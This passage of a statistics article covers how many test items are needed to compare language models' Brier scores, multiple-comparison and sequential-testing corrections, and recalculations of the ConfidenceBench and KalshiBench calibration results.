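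Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that an advantage of 0.01 would need four times as many predictions, but that holds only if the forecasts still differ from the market price by 0.15. If an agent always states the true chance, its expected advantage is the square of the difference between its forecast and the market price, so a smaller advantage means its forecasts are closer to the price. Such an agent would need about 310 predictions to show an advantage of 0.02 and about 620 to show one of 0.01.

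The paper tests the calculation on simulated agents that use real models' names only as placeholders. After about 350 predictions, the three agents designed to have more information than the market had measured advantages of 0.003 to 0.005, none of them statistically significant.

### Tables with many models

Five models make ten pairs, and fifteen make 105. If we test every pair at the 5% level, some differences will probably look significant by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, 2.81 replaces 1.96 in the formula, which raises the number of items needed by 70%, from 233 to 395 for A and B. With 105 comparisons, the number needed is about 2.4 times that for a single comparison.

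The *Holm correction* gives the same protection and is never stricter. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the second with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Chandrahas applied it to nine models' published accuracies on MMLU, a test of 14,042 exam questions. Of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other, three (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairs. Without the correction, each would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03 by the usual approximation. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the item-level results were not public. A paired test might well have found some of these three gaps significant.

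The results also depend on which comparisons the correction covers. Mirzaei made 36 comparisons between a method and the baseline. After correcting within each combination of model and test, the method was reliably worse in ten of them. Only two of those ten results remained after correcting across all 36. An evaluator should choose the comparisons before seeing the results, and can greatly reduce the number of items needed by including only the two or three comparisons that matter.

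### Checking the results as they come in

Testing after every batch of results and stopping once the difference is significant raises the chance of a false positive. Evaluators may be tempted to do this on a benchmark like Foresight Arena, where results arrive over months as events resolve. If two models are equally good, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. With ten batches, the chance is 19%.

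A simple remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% significance level among them. With five checks at 1% each, comparing A and B takes at most 347 items instead of 233, and the test may stop earlier if the difference is clear.

An evaluator who doesn't know in advance how many times they will check the results needs a test that stays valid for any number of checks. Kotawala uses one that works like a running bet against the claim that two models are equally accurate. The stake starts at 1 and grows when one model accounts for most of the questions that only one of the two gets right. If the models are equally accurate, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Allowing any number of checks roughly doubled the number of items required on MMLU-Pro and left five of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved instead of four.

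### Small tests exaggerate

A small test usually misses a true difference, and the significant estimates it produces tend to be too large. With 50 items and unrelated penalties, the standard error for A and B is 0.046, so only estimates above 0.09 in B's favour are significant. Power is 25%, and the significant estimates average 0.118, about twice the true difference. With 233 items, the significant estimates are about 12% too high on average.

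If the true difference were 0.01, the same 50 items would give a significant result only about 6% of the time. Those significant estimates would be about eleven times too large on average, and more than a quarter would favour the wrong model.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimated these errors for their five ways of organising calls to Claude, which they had compared on 94 markets. For the four pairs that included the consensus arrangement, statistically significant estimates would average about 1.5 to 1.6 times the true difference. For most of the other pairs, the factor was 2.4 to 3.5. They also calculated that about 500 markets would be enough to detect the difference in each of the four consensus pairs after correcting for ten comparisons, and about 2,500 would be enough for five more pairs. The last pair differed by only 0.0002, which would take more than a million markets to detect.

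These figures assume that the true differences equal the observed ones. That is probably optimistic for the consensus arrangement, which stood out because it had the worst score on this sample. If the true differences were two-thirds as large, a comparison would need 2.25 times as many markets, or more than 1,000.

### Choosing δ before the test

With enough items, almost any difference becomes detectable. At a standard deviation of 0.2, a test of 100,000 items can detect a Brier difference of 0.002, which few users would notice. The evaluator therefore has to set δ to the smallest difference that would change a decision.

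One way is to translate δ into a calibration error. If a calibrated model began to overstate every confidence by 10 percentage points, its Brier score would rise by 0.01. Overstating by 14 points would add 0.02, and overstating by 22 points would add 0.05.

A difference in Brier score can also be translated into losses for a user. Suppose the user relies on an answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, and loses t by relying on a wrong answer or 1 − t by discarding a right one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss is c²/2 for a wrong answer with confidence c and (1 − c)²/2 for a right one. This is half the Brier penalty, so a difference of 0.02 comes to 10 units of loss per 1,000 answers. At a threshold of 0.5, where either kind of error loses half a unit, that would be 20 errors. A user who knows the threshold in advance can do better by computing each answer's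 loss at that threshold and using the difference in losses as D.

It makes little sense to choose a δ smaller than the variation between retrained versions of the same model. In the forecasting study by Turtel and colleagues, retraining with the same reward changed the Brier score by up to 0.005.

After the test, the evaluator can compare the interval with both zero and δ. If the whole interval lies above δ, the difference is large enough to matter. If it lies between zero and δ, the difference is real but too small to act on. If it includes both zero and δ, the test had too few items to decide, and it would be wrong to report "no difference".

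To show that two models are practically equal, the whole interval has to lie between −δ and δ. If the true difference is zero, you need about a third more items for an 80% chance of showing this than for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ. With the variances of A and B and a δ of 0.06, you need 312 items to show equality and 233 to detect a difference.

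## Two published comparisons recalculated

ConfidenceBench grades each model on its own answers, while KalshiBench grades all models on the same events. Both papers draw conclusions about self-knowledge from Brier scores, and several of those conclusions change on recalculation. The figures below are recalculated from the papers' published tables rather than from item-level results, so some are approximate.

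### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench has 200 questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, word lookup (such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel) and "unknowable" facts (such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day). ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models on all the questions three times and averaged the scores. They also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question.

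Among the 16 participants, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and the volunteer had 0.105. But Gemini was right on 82.7% of questions and the volunteer on 70.5%. A constant forecast equal to Gemini's accuracy would score 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, and one equal to the volunteer's would score 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208. Gemini's skill is therefore 1 − 0.103/0.143 = 0.28, and the volunteer's is 1 − 0.105/0.208 = 0.50.

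| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.758 | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.721 | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.705 | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
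| GPT-5 Low | 0.749 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
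| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

The volunteer's high skill may be partly due to internet access, because someone who can search knows whether they found the right page or ran out of time and guessed.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, because Claude Opus 4.6 has the lower Brier score before rounding. That difference is less than 0.001. On the paper's own calibration measure, the ECE, GPT-5 Standard (0.067) does slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.069) and Gemini (0.086). The gap in skill between Claude and Gemini, 0.44 against 0.28, is better evidence that accuracy and good confidence can come apart.

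### The baseline of 0.1875

Five models have a Brier score above 0.1875, which the paper describes as worse than a calibrated random baseline. But that baseline is for a guesser who is right a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, is right on 67.3% of questions and scores 0.191. If it always stated 0.673, the best constant confidence for that accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.220, which is worse.

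The baseline is too easy for very accurate models to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beats it by 0.085, but stating 0.827 on every question would beat it by 0.044. About half of Gemini's margin therefore requires no ability to tell one question from another.

Refusals raise the skill scores of the GPT-5 models. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 112 of its 600 attempts, mostly on word-lookup questions, where many models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. Each refusal counts as a random answer with 25% confidence, so Nano's score benefits from low confidence that it never stated. The refusals should contribute about 28 right answers and an average penalty of 0.1875. Removing them leaves Nano with an accuracy of about 81% and a Brier score of about 0.120 on the other 488 attempts. Its skill on those attempts is 0.22, compared with 0.36 on all 600. The same adjustment lowers GPT-5 Mini from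 0.35 to 0.27 but GPT-5 Standard only from 0.35 to 0.32. Without this adjustment, the two small models appear to judge their own answers as well as the large one does.

### Skill within each category

The volunteer was right on 88% of the mathematics questions, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. Anyone can see which category a question belongs to, so stating those four percentages would take no insight into individual answers. This forecast would score

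(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.44 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 4 = 0.157.

Against it, the volunteer's skill falls from 0.50 to 1 − 0.105/0.157 = 0.33.

The published figures are also inconsistent. With 50 questions per category, the four percentages average 66%, or 132 right answers out of 200, but the overall accuracy of 70.5% means 141. The paper doesn't explain the nine extra right answers. The volunteer's skill within categories would be 0.27 if all nine were word lookups, or 0.38 if all nine were unknowable questions.

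ffrench-Constant and colleagues show category accuracies for selected models only in a chart, but Gemini's skill within categories can't exceed 0.28. Splitting questions into groups never raises the average of a(1 − a), so the reference can only become harder to beat. It could become much harder. If Gemini were right on 97% of questions in three categories and 40% of the unknowable ones, its overall accuracy would be about 82.7%, as published. The category forecast would then score 0.082, and Gemini's skill would be −0.26. A table of its past accuracy by category would be more useful than its stated confidence.

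The paper reports that strong models tend to state 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but answer far more than 25% of them correctly. Gemini must have been right on at least 31% of them, even if it got all 150 other questions right. Accuracy should be about 25% on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, so the options may contain clues. In that case, a stated 25% may accurately reflect that the model lacks the fact, but the model still loses points because its guesses are better than chance.

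### Error bars between runs

The error bars on ConfidenceBench show the standard deviation across three runs on the same 200 questions, so they don't show how much the scores would change with different questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.5% in every run, but the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.745 × 0.255/200) = 0.031, or about three percentage points.

Suppose the paired differences in Brier score between two participants have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 200 questions, the standard error is 0.014, and the 95% interval extends 0.028 on either side of the estimate. If the estimated gap is 0.002, either participant could still have a clear lead. Detecting a true difference of 0.002 with 80% power would take (2.80 × 0.2/0.002)² ≈ 78,000 questions.

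The assumed standard deviation is plausible. Turtel and colleagues tested five trained models on 965 questions, and their intervals extended 0.009 to 0.012 on either side of the estimates. With 200 questions, the intervals would extend about 0.020 to 0.027. The models also forecast the same events, which usually makes the differences between them less variable.

The volunteer's advantage over Gemini in a(1 − a) − Brier is 0.103 − 0.040 = 0.063, much larger than the gap in their raw scores. Even if the differences on this measure had a standard deviation of 0.3 per item, the standard error would be 0.021, a third of the advantage. The advantage probably isn't due to which questions were sampled, though part of it comes from differences between categories. It also comes from only one volunteer, and another person might do much better or worse.

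An earlier version of the benchmark, on the website *Confidence Bench*, used a different scoring rule. A wrong answer given with maximum confidence lost ten times as many points as a right one gained, so maximum confidence was worthwhile only for someone right at least 91% of the time. The human tester scored 397, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. The site presented this as a decisive human lead. These scores are hard to compare with the newer result because the questions, the models and the scoring rule all changed.

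### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, by Lukas Nel, introduced KalshiBench with 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events. The questions closed in October and November 2025. Nel prompts the model for some reasoning, an answer of "yes" or "no", and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is "yes". He divides this number by 100 and scores the result as the probability of yes.

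The outcome was yes for 121 questions, or 40.3%. A constant forecast of 0.403 has a Brier score of 0.403 × 0.597 = 0.2407. Of the five models, only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with a score of 0.227 and a skill of 0.057.

The paper gives no interval for this result, but its calibration bins contain enough information to estimate one. For each of ten ranges of stated probability, they give the average number, the number of questions and the share of outcomes that were yes. (The paper labels this last column "accuracy", but for Claude it adds up to 121 questions, the number of yes outcomes, while Claude answered 208 correctly.)

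In the top bin, for example, Claude's stated probability averaged 0.946 over 20 questions, 14 of which resolved yes. On each of those 14, Claude's penalty minus the constant forecast's was 0.054² − 0.597² = −0.353. On each of the six that resolved no, the difference was 0.946² − 0.403² = 0.732. Across all ten bins, the mean difference is −0.014 and the standard deviation is 0.246. The standard error is 0.246/√300 = 0.014, and the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.042 to 0.014.

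The interval for skill runs from about −0.06 to 0.17, so Claude may have no advantage over the constant forecast. If the true difference is 0.014, a test would need about 2,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### GPT-5.2's numbers don't match its answers

GPT-5.2-XHigh, a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length, had the worst result on KalshiBench, with a Brier score of 0.433 and a skill of −0.799. The rest of the paper gives strong reasons to doubt these figures.

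Only one of the model's 300 numbers is below 50. If the other 299 are probabilities of yes, the model gave yes a probability of at least 50% on almost every question. But it answered "no" to 231 questions, so at least 230 of those answers came with a number of 50 or higher. If it had answered "yes" whenever the number was 50 or higher, its accuracy would have been about 41% instead of 65.3%.

A likely explanation is that the model often answered "no" and then stated its confidence in "no". This mistake is easy to make because the prompt defines the number as confidence in "yes", but the next instruction is that a forecaster who is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in the chosen answer. If a model answers "no" with 90% confidence, the implied probability of "yes" is 0.10. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty should be 0.01, but treating the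 90% as the probability of "yes" gives 0.81.

Another table in the paper supports this explanation. It shows that 27.7% of GPT-5.2-XHigh's answers were wrong when its confidence was above 90%, so about 72% were right. The calibration bins put its "accuracy" in the same confidence range at 33.7%, and the paper calls this a catastrophic gap. Both figures can be correct, because the 33.7% is the share of events that happened and most of the model's answers were "no".

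### Rescoring the five models

The published averages allow an approximate rescoring without the individual replies. If c is confidence in the chosen answer and z is 1 when that answer is right, expanding the square gives

Brier = mean(c²) − 2 × mean(cz) + a.

For GPT-5.2-XHigh, the calibration bins give a mean c² of about 0.663, after a small allowance for the spread within bins. Its average confidence was 0.801, and its average on the 34.7% of answers that were wrong was 0.769. The mean of cz is therefore 0.801 − 0.347 × 0.769 = 0.534. With an accuracy of 0.653, its Brier score is

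0.663 − 1.069 + 0.653 = 0.247.

Its skill against the 40.3% constant is then −0.03 instead of −0.80. The constant is still a valid reference because, on a yes-or-no question, confidence in the answer has the same squared error as the probability of yes it implies.

The same calculation works for the other models if a number below 50 means confidence in "no", so that 10 becomes 90% confidence. Nel's table of average confidence appears to use this conversion, since applying it to the bins reproduces the published average for each of the five models to within about 0.1 percentage points.

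| Model | "No" answers | With a number of 50 or more, at least | Brier, published | Brier, rescored | Skill, published | Skill, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 14 | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 161 | 0.339 | 0.222 | −0.41 | 0.08 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 141 | 0.347 | 0.235 | −0.45 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 230 | 0.433 | 0.247 | −0.80 | −0.03 |
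| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 108 | 0.346 | 0.262 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

The mismatch affects four of the five models but hardly affects Claude, the only model with a good published score. After rescoring, three models do better than the constant forecast and two do worse. None differs from it by more than 0.024, which is not statistically significant if the other models' standard errors are close to Claude's 0.014. The paper's finding that most models do worse than the base rate therefore depends mainly on its interpretation of the models' numbers.

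The rescoring may be too generous because it treats the number as confidence in the answer whenever the two disagree. Some replies may really have been inconsistent, for example a "no" from a model that assigned yes a slightly higher probability. This matters most for Claude, because a few such replies could account for the whole improvement from 0.227 to 0.217.

Rescoring also doesn't remove the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-XHigh's average confidence is 15 points above its accuracy, though its published ECE of 0.395 suggests a much larger gap. The gap is 16 points for Qwen, 12 for Kimi, 9 for DeepSeek and 4.5 for Claude. The three models that Nel describes as reasoning at length or as having enhanced reasoning still have the largest gaps, which gives some support to the paper's claim that reasoning worsens calibration. But the models differ in many other ways. ConfidenceBench included the same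 GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort, and the lowest level had the worst Brier score.

The rescored results are less favourable when each model's own accuracy is the reference. If Claude had stated its accuracy, 0.693, as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.213, slightly better than its rescored 0.217. Only DeepSeek has positive skill against this reference, at 0.03. The own-accuracy reference tests whether a model's confidence adds any information to its answers, whereas the yes-rate reference tests whether the model forecasts events better than someone who knows only how often they happen.

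### Checking the explanation

A file listing each model's answer and number for every question, along with the outcome, would settle most of this. With it, a reader could count the "no" answers that came with a number above 50 and recompute the Brier score with those numbers subtracted from 100. The written reasoning would help with doubtful cases. If the reasoning describes an event as very unlikely, the answer is "no" and the number is 95, the number almost certainly means 95% confidence in "no".

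Nel appears not to have published a correction or reply. A copy of the record for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* archived in January 2026 lists only the original version of 17 December 2025. Researchers continue to cite the result. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) mention that frontier models were mostly worse than the base rate on Kalshi questions, but they don't discuss the mismatch.

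Their own experiment avoids the problem by asking only for a probability. *Hindcast* (2026), a benchmark that replays past prediction markets, also avoids it by counting any probability above 0.5 as a "yes" answer.

Li and colleagues tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket. On the roughly 1,500 that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, always forecasting the base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.216. Four Claude models scored 0.024 to 0.033 lower, a skill of 0.11 to 0.15. The 95% intervals for their scores extended about 0.01 either side, so they excluded the base-rate score.

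Some of that advantage could come from memory. According to the paper, the training data for three of the four Claude models ends after 30 June 2025, so it may include some of the outcomes. But the fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025 and the best score, 0.183, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation. The questions and models all differ from KalshiBench's, so this result can't confirm the rescoring, but it shows that language models can beat a base rate on market questions when the prompt makes clear what the number means.
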